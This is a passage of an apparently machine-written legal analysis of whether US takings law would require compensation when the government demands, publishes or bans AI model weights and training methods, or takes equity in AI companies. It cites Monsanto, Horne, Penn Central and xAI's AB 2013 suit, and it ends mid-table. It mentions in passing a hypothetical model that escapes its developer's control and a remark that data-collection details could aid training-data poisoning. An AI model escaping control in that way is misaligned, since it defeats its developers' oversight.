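The Supreme Court first held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets that are property under state law. Missouri law treated them as property, and the Court noted that an owner can sell a trade secret, put it in a trust or lose it in a bankruptcy. The EPA argued that the federal pesticide law had overridden any rights Missouri gave Monsanto. The justices replied that the Takings Clause would mean nothing if Congress could do that.

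The rest of the case depended on when Monsanto had submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Could using or publishing the data be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the EPA could use or publish safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that qualified as a trade secret, or use it for a rival without the owner's consent | Yes |
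| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, then use by rivals, who had to offer payment until the fifteenth year; the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

Monsanto could not complain about the last period because it knew the terms and submitted its data anyway to sell pesticides. For the earliest period, it pointed to a criminal statute that punishes officials who leak trade secrets without authority. The Court did not accept this as a promise of secrecy, and reasoned that a company in an industry that had long worried the public should have expected that Congress might one day want the data published. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on this point and thought publishing the oldest data would also be a taking.

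In the middle period, though, Congress had given companies an "explicit governmental guarantee". A company could mark its data as a trade secret when it submitted them, and it had good reason to rely on the guarantee. Breaking it would be a taking even though Monsanto could still use the data, because the secret was valuable only while competitors did not have it.

So Monsanto might have run two equally expensive tests a few years apart and had a constitutional claim for only one. If an AI company gives its weights to a government agency for safety testing, the agency's written promises would therefore matter more than how much the company spent on training.

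Even for the middle period, the Supreme Court would not let Monsanto block the EPA, because the company had a way to get paid:

1. A rival that wanted to rely on Monsanto's tests had to offer compensation.
2. If they could not agree on an amount, either could start binding arbitration. A court could review the result only for fraud or misrepresentation.
3. If Monsanto refused to take part, it lost its claim against the rival.
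4. If arbitration left Monsanto with less than the market value it had lost, it could sue the United States for the rest under the Tucker Act, which allows claims for money against the federal government.

Nobody had yet gone through arbitration over Monsanto's data, so the Court never found that the government had taken anything. Musser suggests that regulators put a similar arbitration procedure into AI disclosure laws, since a judge would then be unlikely to strike down the whole law or question the amount awarded.

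### How judges decide whether the government has taken something

When the government takes possession of property, the owner does not have to prove that the loss was severe. The Supreme Court applied this rule to ordinary goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to give up part of their crop in some years. The Court treated the order as a taking even though the growers might eventually have received some of the proceeds.

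A regulation can also be a taking if it leaves the owner in possession but eliminates "all economically beneficial use" of the property. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land, and judges disagree about whether it applies to property other than land.

When the loss is less than total, judges weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). In that case, the city refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it.

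- Economic impact: how much value the rule destroys. The railway could still run the station at a profit.
- Reasonable investment-backed expectations: whether the owner put money in while reasonably relying on the law to stay as it was. The railway had always used the site as a station and could continue to.
- Character of the government's action: whether the rule looks more like an acquisition of property or like an ordinary adjustment of rights for the common good. The landmark law did not let the city occupy or use the building.

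The railway lost, as owners usually do under this test. The results are hard to predict because the Court has never given the factors fixed weights. In *Monsanto*, for example, the expectations factor was strong enough to decide the matter alone.

Much also depends on what a judge counts as the property. Publishing one training method might reduce the value of the whole company by 2%, but it would destroy all the value of the secret itself. *Monsanto* supports treating the secret as the property, since the justices ignored the uses that the data would still have had after publication.

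Judges disagreed about this in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's additives in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if it had a reasonable scientific basis to think this "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and had tried and failed to copy each other's by chemical analysis. The state did not dispute that publishing the lists would probably end the formulas' secrecy. The companies already gave similar lists to Texas, which kept them confidential, and had never challenged that requirement.

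The companies won by two votes to one. Judge Bruce Selya thought that publishing a secret destroys it completely, so the total-loss rule applied. Judge Juan Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors instead but reached the same result, because the harm to the companies was potentially enormous and the state had shown only a possible benefit. Judge Kermit Lipez applied the same factors and would have upheld the law. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

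Holland & Knight (2004) noted that it was odd for the companies to get an injunction, because the Takings Clause provides only for "just compensation". Massachusetts had offered no way to pay them. The Supreme Court has since indicated, in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), that judges should not normally block a taking if the owner can sue for money. A company in the same position today might therefore be compensated but still have to publish.

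The Ninth Circuit ruled the other way in a more recent case, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Drug makers had challenged an Oregon law that requires them to report information about drug prices. Oregon may not post a trade secret online unless disclosure is in the public interest. A district court held that publishing secrets under that exception would be a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. Inverse Condemnation, a blog about property law, noted that Oregon had not published any trade secrets.

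The drug makers asked the Supreme Court to take the case in February 2026. *SCOTUS considers PhRMA challenge to trade secret disclosures* (Serebrov, 2026) reported that the challenge was still pending in June. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), the drug makers object to what they see as a rule that companies in "highly regulated" industries can never reasonably expect to keep their secrets. If such a rule stood, each new AI law would weaken AI companies' takings claims.

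### Whether the Constitution protects patents

The Takings Clause clearly protects a secret recipe but might not protect a patent, even though the government itself grants patents. The doubt about patents comes mainly from two cases.

In *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2006), Zoltek complained that contractors had used its patented carbon-fibre process for the F-22 fighter. Some of the work had taken place in Japan, which seemed to rule out an ordinary section 1498 claim for government use of a patent, so Zoltek argued that the government had taken its property. A divided federal appeals court rejected this argument, relying on an 1894 Supreme Court decision that treated infringement by the government as a wrongful act rather than a taking. In 2012 the same court vacated its ruling after deciding that Zoltek could sue under section 1498, and it left the constitutional question open.

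In *Oil States Energy Services v. Greene's Energy Group* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the patent office could cancel a patent without a trial in court, because a patent is a "public franchise" that comes with that condition. The majority added that its decision did not mean patents fell outside the Takings Clause. Three years earlier, in *Horne*, the Court had approvingly quoted a statement from an 1882 opinion that the government may not use a patented invention without just compensation.

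The case against constitutional protection is therefore weaker than the two rulings first suggest. The question matters most to owners whom section 1498 leaves out, and much less to frontier AI companies, because *Monsanto* already covers their trade secrets.

### A demand for a copy of the weights

Suppose the government orders an AI company to hand over a copy of its best model so an agency can run it. The company keeps the original and continues to sell access to it.

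The company would argue that this is like taking the raisins, because it owned something nobody else had and the government now has it too. *Monsanto* describes the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret. A dispute over President Nixon's papers and tapes also helps the company. Congress put them in government custody in 1974. Nixon could still consult and copy them, but a federal appeals court held in 1992 that he was owed compensation, and the government eventually settled with his estate for $18 million.

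The government would reply that a growing pile of raisins at the agency means a smaller pile for the grower, whereas copying a file leaves the company with everything it had before. If the agency kept the weights secret, no competitor would gain anything. This is a better argument about the amount owed than about whether a taking occurred. A company that lost only the government's business might be entitled to something like a licence fee, while one whose weights went to a rival contractor could claim far more. ("Government shareholdings, from AIG and Intel to proposals for AI companies" covers how courts set the amount.)

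The government would do better to make a copy of the weights a condition of a licence than to simply order a company to hand one over. Congress could require such a licence to operate a large model. Musser proposes a version of this approach for disclosure rules, in which the government requires information in exchange for a licence and does not promise to keep it secret. Under *Monsanto*, a company that accepted those terms would have trouble claiming later that it had expected anything else.

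Some scholars think that this would be enough, while others argue that the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a permit. *Horne* supports the second view. The government had argued that raisin growers chose to enter the market, just as Monsanto had. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and wrote, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The stronger the evidence that an AI model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, the more the model resembles a pesticide. But while safety testing would justify requiring a copy for the testers, it perhaps would not justify requiring one for the Air Force to use in planning strikes.

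### An order to publish the training methods

An order to publish a company's full training recipe would harm the company more than a demand for a private copy, because every competitor could read it. The company would have a good case under Selya's approach and a fair one under *Penn Central*, at least for methods it developed before anyone proposed such a law. Its case would be weaker for later methods and in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

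California already has a much milder requirement. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. The law covers models released since 2022, except those that only a federal agency can use for national security or defence.

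xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no secrets, while arguing that the state might demand more. Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries without suing. (xAI has since become SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.)

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims that its choice of sources, the size of its datasets and its cleaning methods are trade secrets, which it protects with confidentiality agreements and need-to-know access. Its main takings argument is that publication removes the right to exclude others and is therefore automatically a taking. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because California let union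 organisers onto private farms.

xAI also argues that it would win under all three *Penn Central* factors. It began investing in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced the bill. Rivals could use the information to copy its models. And consumers, in its view, care about how a model performs and could do little with a description of its datasets.

In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a high-level summary would reveal anything xAI owns. A company with a valuable trick for filtering data, for example, could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the trick. Hattingh knows of no one who has won by arguing that publishing a trade secret is automatically a taking. Judge Selya accepted a version of this argument in the tobacco case, but neither of the other judges joined him.

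Hattingh notes that California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, so a new industry should have expected regulation. Applying the law back to 2022 is harder to defend, because a company cannot withdraw a model from a market it has already entered. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the same purposes as public disclosure.

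Musser's account of the technology partly supports xAI. Even general information about how a company collects data can help an attacker plant false material online for the next model to learn from. Publication therefore carries a real security risk, but that risk would not show that xAI's particular summary contained a trade secret.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he agreed that xAI had the right to sue and that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had described the industry in general terms and never alleged that its own datasets were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It also acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". To get further, xAI will have to tell the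 court more about what it wants to keep secret, though it could ask to do so under seal.

Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction either. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so xAI could lose it and still win at trial.

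### An order to stop running a model

A ban on a product, unlike a demand for information, lets the company keep its secret but ends the income from it. The government gets nothing it can use, and courts have generally regarded that as a reason not to make the government pay compensation.

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when making beer was legal. Kansas then prohibited alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a ban on using property in ways the legislature considers harmful to health, morals or safety "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking". Mugler still owned the building and could use it for something else.

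The Court applied similar reasoning to gold mines in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In 1942 the federal government had ordered most of them to close so that miners and machinery could go to more useful wartime work. Nobody had claimed the mines were dangerous, but the Court denied the owners compensation because the government had never occupied or operated them. An AI company that had to switch off a model to free its chips for military work might also be denied compensation, provided the government did not take over the chips.

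*Lucas* is the main obstacle to applying *Mugler* to every ban. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, intending to build houses. Two years later the state barred him from building anything permanent that people could live in, and a trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. The state argued that it was preventing harm to the coast. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that this argument could not decide the case, because a legislature can describe almost any rule as preventing harm. If a rule removes all the value of land, the government must pay the owner unless property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do.

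But Scalia treated personal property differently. He wrote that states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce, so an owner of personal property should know that a new rule "might even render his property economically worthless". He qualified this as applying at least to property whose only profitable use is to be sold or made for sale. Model weights are personal property, so this passage is probably the government's best argument against an AI company. The company could try to argue that its weights fall outside that description, since it normally sells the model's answers and keeps the weights.

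The bump-stock cases tested the point. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people in Las Vegas in 2017, the federal government decided that the existing ban on machine guns covered them. Owners who had bought them legally, some with written assurance from officials that the devices were lawful, had until March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in, and received no compensation.

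Some bump stock owners sued for payment. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against them, reasoning that buyers had never had a secure right to keep the devices because Congress had already banned machine guns and let an agency interpret the ban. Maryland had passed its own law against bump stocks, and in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020) another appeals court held that the state did not have to pay because it had not taken the devices for public use. Judge Julius Richardson dissented, arguing that a law requiring people to give up goods they lawfully own is a taking.

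The reasoning in *McCutchen* now looks weak. The Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that a bump stock is not a machine gun, so the ban that supposedly limited the owners' rights had never applied to bump stocks. That decision came five years after the deadline for destroying the devices. An AI company that deleted its weights under an order that later proved unlawful would be in the same position, and could recover the model only by training it again. *Hogan* does not depend on the meaning of "machine gun" and is still the better precedent for a government that wants to ban a model.

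### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use.

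Whether the government would have to pay depends heavily on whether Reason is right about that. A company has no property right in a superintelligence it has not built. Even if it has spent billions of dollars preparing to build one, courts do not normally treat a lost opportunity as something the government has taken. A pause on new training runs would also let companies keep their current models, chips and customers, much as New York let the railway keep its station.

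If the bill did cover existing models, the government would still have the better of the precedents:

- Its purpose is public safety, as in *Mugler*, and the danger it addresses is far greater than a brewery's.
- The total-loss rule may not apply to model weights, since *Lucas* was about land and Scalia excluded most goods.
- The government would not be acquiring anything. Judges in the gold-mine and Maryland cases thought this was decisive.
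- AI companies could hardly claim surprise, because several of their own leaders have warned about extinction and asked for regulation. Anthropic put human extinction among the risk factors in its share offering.

Other businesses that lost money would have even weaker claims. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, and the government made the contract worthless by requisitioning the mill's entire output. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed the buyer nothing. A cloud company whose largest tenant no longer needed its data centres would also have trouble getting compensation.

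The AI companies would also have serious arguments. Mugler kept a quarter of his brewery's value, whereas a model that nobody may run is worth almost nothing. The companies spent their money when the work was legal and federal agencies were among their customers. Warning that a technology needs regulation is not the same as consenting to a ban without payment. Judges might want better evidence of danger than a congressional finding, particularly if hundreds of millions of people had used the model without disaster. Scalia's remark about goods was not necessary to decide a case about land, so a court that disliked the result could decline to follow it. It would then probably turn to the *Penn Central* factors, where a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would count for a lot.

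The companies would have their best chance of winning compensation if the government banned private use of a model and then ran it itself. That would look much more like an acquisition than a safety measure, and *Horne* would apply if officials had collected the weights from the company. Exempting the military from an otherwise general ban could therefore be very expensive for the government. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring companies to delete or lock away the banned models without giving anyone a copy.

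The government might not have to pay even for property it deliberately destroyed if officials could show an immediate danger. In 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army blew up oil terminals there so that Japan could not use them. The Army paid the oil companies for their fuel and vehicles, but in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Supreme Court held that it owed nothing for the terminals. A statute that Congress had debated for months would be hard to defend on the same basis, though an emergency order against one model that had escaped its developer's control would be easier to defend.

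A court would probably not make the government pay for a ban on systems that do not exist yet, but it could rule either way on current models. A takings claim might win the companies money but would not normally stop the ban. Congress could also choose to pay without being forced to, as it did for patents and fissile material in 1946, but that would be a difficult vote with companies worth more than a trillion dollars.

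Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Companies could keep selling their existing models under such a law, so they would have much less to claim compensation for. The ban could still take away what investors were paying for if they had valued the companies mainly on the expectation that each model would help build the next.

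## Government shareholdings, from AIG and Intel to proposals for AI companies

A government can become a part-owner of an AI company without banning its model or seizing the company. It can buy shares from a willing company, press a reluctant one to hand them over, or pass a law requiring the transfer. Officials seldom need a law, because most large companies want something from the government, such as a loan, a grant or a permit.

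In the mid-1930s, Harrell writes, a U.S. federal agency created to rescue banks held stakes in about half of the country's banks. From the 1950s, the government generally took shares only in bailouts and planned to sell them once the crisis had passed. That changed sharply in President Trump's second term. Roytburg (2026) counted 30 deals by July 2026 in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. By 1 December, the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

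### The rescue of AIG

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) was about to run out of cash. It had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt, and no private lender would rescue it. On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion, initially at about 12% interest, if the government also got 79.9% of the company. AIG's directors had a few hours to decide, and they accepted because the alternative was bankruptcy. The government then replaced the chief executive. When the government sold its last shares in December 2012, its profit on the whole rescue was about $22.7 billion.

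Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had broken the law because its emergency powers let it lend and charge interest, but not take over the borrower. He held that AIG's consent did not make the takeover legal, since a company cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld.

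Wheeler still awarded no damages. Starr wanted him to compare the outcome with a loan made without the demand for shares, but he compared it with no loan at all. Without a loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would probably have lost everything.

In 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling that the stake was unlawful. It held that Starr lacked standing, the right to bring the claim, because any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, whose board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no binding decision settles whether the Federal Reserve could demand the shares.

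Wheeler's reasoning on damages would greatly weaken a claim by an AI company that could no longer pay for its data centres and needed a federal loan to survive. It would have little effect on a healthy company's claim, because the shares would clearly have been worth something without the government's intervention.

### Intel and U.S. Steel

The chipmaker Intel was struggling in August 2025 but did not face imminent bankruptcy. Early that month Trump demanded that its chief executive resign. On 22 August the company announced that the government would get 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of Intel, at $20.47 each, about $4 below the market price. The government also got a warrant to buy up to another 5% at $20 a share, which it could use only if Intel gave up majority ownership of its factory business. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

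The government paid for the $8.9 billion of shares with money it had already awarded Intel in grants. About $5.7 billion came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Whether Intel got a bad deal depends on whether it would otherwise have received the grants in full. Harrell suspects that Intel was too far behind on its factories to meet the grant conditions, so it may have sold the shares for money it would not otherwise have received. Under the deal, the Commerce Department also paid sooner and released Intel from most of its obligations.

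The legal basis for the Intel deal was weak but defensible. The CHIPS Act neither authorises nor forbids the government to take shares. It lets the Commerce Department give "financial assistance" and sign contracts on whatever terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 Sanders and another senator proposed requiring companies to give up shares or warrants in return for grants, but the Senate never adopted the proposal. Harrell thinks the deal went against the spirit of the law but probably complied with its wording.

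Court documents have since shown how much pressure Intel was under. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) quotes board papers according to which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also recorded advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that Intel should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration.

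Those papers came out because of a suit by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder. The D&O Diary's *Intel derivative suit tests governance implications of government equity stakes* (2026) dates the suit to 5 March 2026. Paisner sued on the company's behalf, which avoids the problem that defeated Starr, but he must show why the decision to sue should not be left to Intel's board. He calls the deal "extortionary" and wants a court to cancel the shares. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the case moved to federal court in April. Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026) gave 10 December as the date of a hearing. If Paisner wins, other companies' shareholders could bring the same kind of suit against government stakes that their directors accepted.

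The government owns a single golden share in U.S. Steel. It has no claim on the profits but much more say over the company than it has at Intel. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed approval to buy U.S. Steel because federal officials review foreign takeovers for risks to national security, and the president can block them. Trump approved the purchase in June 2025 on condition that the government got the share. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel may not:

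- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States;
- change its name;
- cut or delay the investments that Nippon promised;
- move production or jobs abroad;
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary shutdowns.

The veto belongs to Trump personally while he is president and then passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that Trump would block it, the Wall Street Journal reported.

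Harrell notes that the law on foreign takeovers lets officials negotiate "any agreement or condition" that reduces a security risk. A company can still refuse by abandoning the sale. A similar share in an AI company could let officials veto the release of a model or the construction of data centres abroad without buying any of the company's ordinary stock. But officials could use this law to obtain such a share only if a foreign investor wanted a large enough role in the company to trigger a review.

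### The proposals of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but he named no percentage. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest to profit more than populism, and calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

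OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Under that plan, it would donate shares to the government, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In early July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). OpenAI's own 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) dismissed the talk of public dividends and described such a gift as a payment to avoid attacks from Trump.

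Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Anthropic had also called for national wealth funds with stakes in AI. But when OpenAI offered shares, Tech Times described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Those positions are compatible, because a company can support a fund that applies to everyone by law and still not want to give shares to an administration that is trying to exclude it from defence work.

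Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much as Altman. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would work as follows:

1. It applies to any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots.
2. A company that also has other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days.
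3. The AI company pays a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of every class. It must pay again whenever it issues more.
4. A commission of seven members, nominated by the president from lists that congressional leaders supply, votes the shares and puts as many people on the board as the votes allow.
5. Those directors promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

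American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to give the Treasury a half stake, because 50 new shares would be only a third of the total. The think tank also doubts that the commission could obey the bill's ban on coordinating rival companies while its directors pursued the same goals at all of them.

Read literally, the rule about classes would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share, both to the Treasury. Neither the founders nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust could then be sure of getting their way without the Treasury's agreement.

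*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could initially pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. That estimate must include much more than AI labs, since half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth little more than $1 trillion.

By early December 2026, none of these ideas had visibly given a government shares in a frontier AI company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. That control ends in January 2027, but Trump could still veto the bill. He has also talked about a government stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, and White House officials have told reporters to take the idea seriously.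 Primack thinks that Trump has leverage over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that he has already shown he can pressure the company's board into doing what he wants.

Without a new law, Trump could accept donated shares more easily than buy them, because Congress would have to fund a purchase. A 1945 law also restricts agencies from acquiring a company to act on the government's behalf, which Harrell thinks is a bigger obstacle to a controlling stake than to a small one. He identifies one agency that Congress has clearly allowed to hold minority stakes, an agency that finances development projects abroad. The government could perhaps use that agency to hold shares that a company gave up in a deal with another agency.

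### Whether Congress could take half for nothing

Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that Sanders's plan violates the Takings Clause. He writes that stock is private property and that seizing part of it is still a taking, just as seizing half of a house would be. He relies on a Supreme Court case about a small cable box on a landlord's roof.

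*Horne*, the raisin case, would help him more, because it was about goods. The federal programme made growers set aside 47% of their crop in one season and 30% in the next to keep prices up. The government sold those raisins or gave them away, and paid growers whatever was left after its costs, which in one of those years was nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne, California growers, refused to hand over their raisins, and officials fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins plus a penalty of about $200,000.

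Eight of the nine justices agreed that the programme took the growers' property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government has to pay "when it takes your car, just as when it takes your home". This was true even though the government could have limited raisin sales without taking any raisins. On that reasoning, Congress could not defend an unpaid transfer of shares by arguing that it could have taxed half of a company's profits instead.

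The raisin growers had to give up raisins, however, whereas investors would keep all their shares under Sanders's bill. The government could argue that it had taken nothing and that the company had merely created new shares. This argument seems weak, since all the new shares' votes and profits would come at the expense of the old ones. But it raises the same problem as *Starr*, because a court might decide that only the company could sue.

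The government's better reply is that the bill imposes a tax. The Supreme Court said in 2013 that it was "beyond dispute" that taxes are not takings, and it has almost never struck down a federal tax for being too high. Somin answers that Congress could then seize any house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land. Judges look past labels, and several features of the bill make it seem unlike a tax. For example, a company could not pay in cash, and the government would use the shares to help run the business.

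The bill also has a tax problem, separate from takings. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax, such as a tax on owning land, among the states by population, which would be absurd for a tax on AI companies. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, only has to be uniform across the country. That is presumably why the bill describes its tax as one on "systemically important AI activity". But the bill bases the tax on ownership of the company, so a court could decide that it is really a tax on property. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on companies' foreign earnings but left open whether Congress could tax wealth in this way.

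Congress could instead forbid anyone to train a large model without a licence and make the shares a condition of getting one. *Monsanto* would support that condition and *Horne* would limit it, just as they would for a licence that required a copy of the weights. Whatever officials demand in return for a building permit must be related to the harm the building would cause and roughly in proportion to it. If judges applied that test to AI, a licence could perhaps require a government safety expert on the board, but a demand for half the profits would be harder to justify because it would not obviously make a model safer.

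Somin is probably right about the bill as Sanders wrote it, though he dismisses the tax argument too confidently. A tax that companies could pay in cash, or in a small number of non-voting shares, would be much harder to challenge. Somin concedes that Trump's method of bargaining for shares is less obviously unconstitutional.

Owners who sued and won might get money instead of their shares, because Congress would have authorised the transfer. Sanders estimates that a half stake in these companies is worth $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year.

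### How courts measure the loss

The Supreme Court has defined fair market value as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. Courts measure what the owner lost and ignore what the government gained. For a listed company, they would probably start with the share price.

Anthropic's Class F share is much harder to value because it has no claim on profits. Its holders value the control it gives them over the technology, but courts don't compensate owners for personal attachment to property. A buyer might pay a great deal for half the votes in a trillion-dollar company, unless the share's terms made the votes lapse after a sale.

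The market price can also include value that the government created. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land in California to move a railway that a new dam would flood. The owners wanted compensation to include the rise in land prices since the project began. The Supreme Court held that they could not collect that increase if their land had probably been part of the project from the start. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government requisitioned a tugboat during the Second World War and offered the owner $9,000. A lower court awarded him $15,500, but the Supreme Court held that he could not collect the part of the price that came from the government's urgent need for tugs.

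The government would therefore pay an AI company for the value of its ordinary business, including sales to the public, but perhaps not for a jump in its share price after the Pentagon announced that it needed the company's model. Separating the ordinary value from the increase due to the Pentagon's demand would be difficult, because other customers usually want a model that the Pentagon badly wants.

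Compensation is calculated differently when a taking is temporary. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha from 1942 to 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. The company had no other plant, so it closed and its customers went elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that, besides rent for the building, the government owed compensation for any lasting loss of customers, because it had taken over the business and left the company no way to serve them.

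The government may also have to cover losses it causes while running a seized business. It seized a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike and accepted higher labour costs, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26 for the resulting loss. For an AI company, lost customers would probably cost far more than rent. Businesses can switch to a rival's model in days, and some would not return after a six-month seizure.

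### An invented example

Suppose an AI company has 1 billion shares that trade at $800 each, so it is worth $800 billion. A new law makes it issue another 1 billion shares to the Treasury for nothing. No money has come in, so the company is still worth $800 billion. But it now has 2 billion shares worth $400 each, so the original owners have lost $400 billion.

That assumes investors don't mind having the government as a partner. If they thought the government's directors would reduce the company's value by a tenth, to $720 billion, the original owners' half would be worth $360 billion and their loss would be $440 billion. When the government takes part of a piece of land, courts usually also award the owner compensation for damage to the rest, and the shareholders could ask for the same treatment.

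How much the original shareholders recover also depends on who is paid. If the government paid them $400 billion directly, they would recover their full loss. If a court followed *Starr* and decided that the claim belonged to the company, the same payment would go to a company half owned by the Treasury, and the original shareholders would recover only $200 billion. To compensate them fully through the company, the government would have to pay it $800 billion, which is also what the new shares would have cost at the market price.

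The share price would probably fall before the law took effect. If investors thought there was an even chance of an unpaid transfer, a share worth $800 without the transfer and $400 with it would trade at around $600. If a court then based compensation on the price on the last day before the law took effect, the government would pay less because of its own threat.

| What happens before the transfer | Market value on the last day | Value without the threat | Owed at the market price | Owed if the court removes the threat |
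|---|---|---|---|---|
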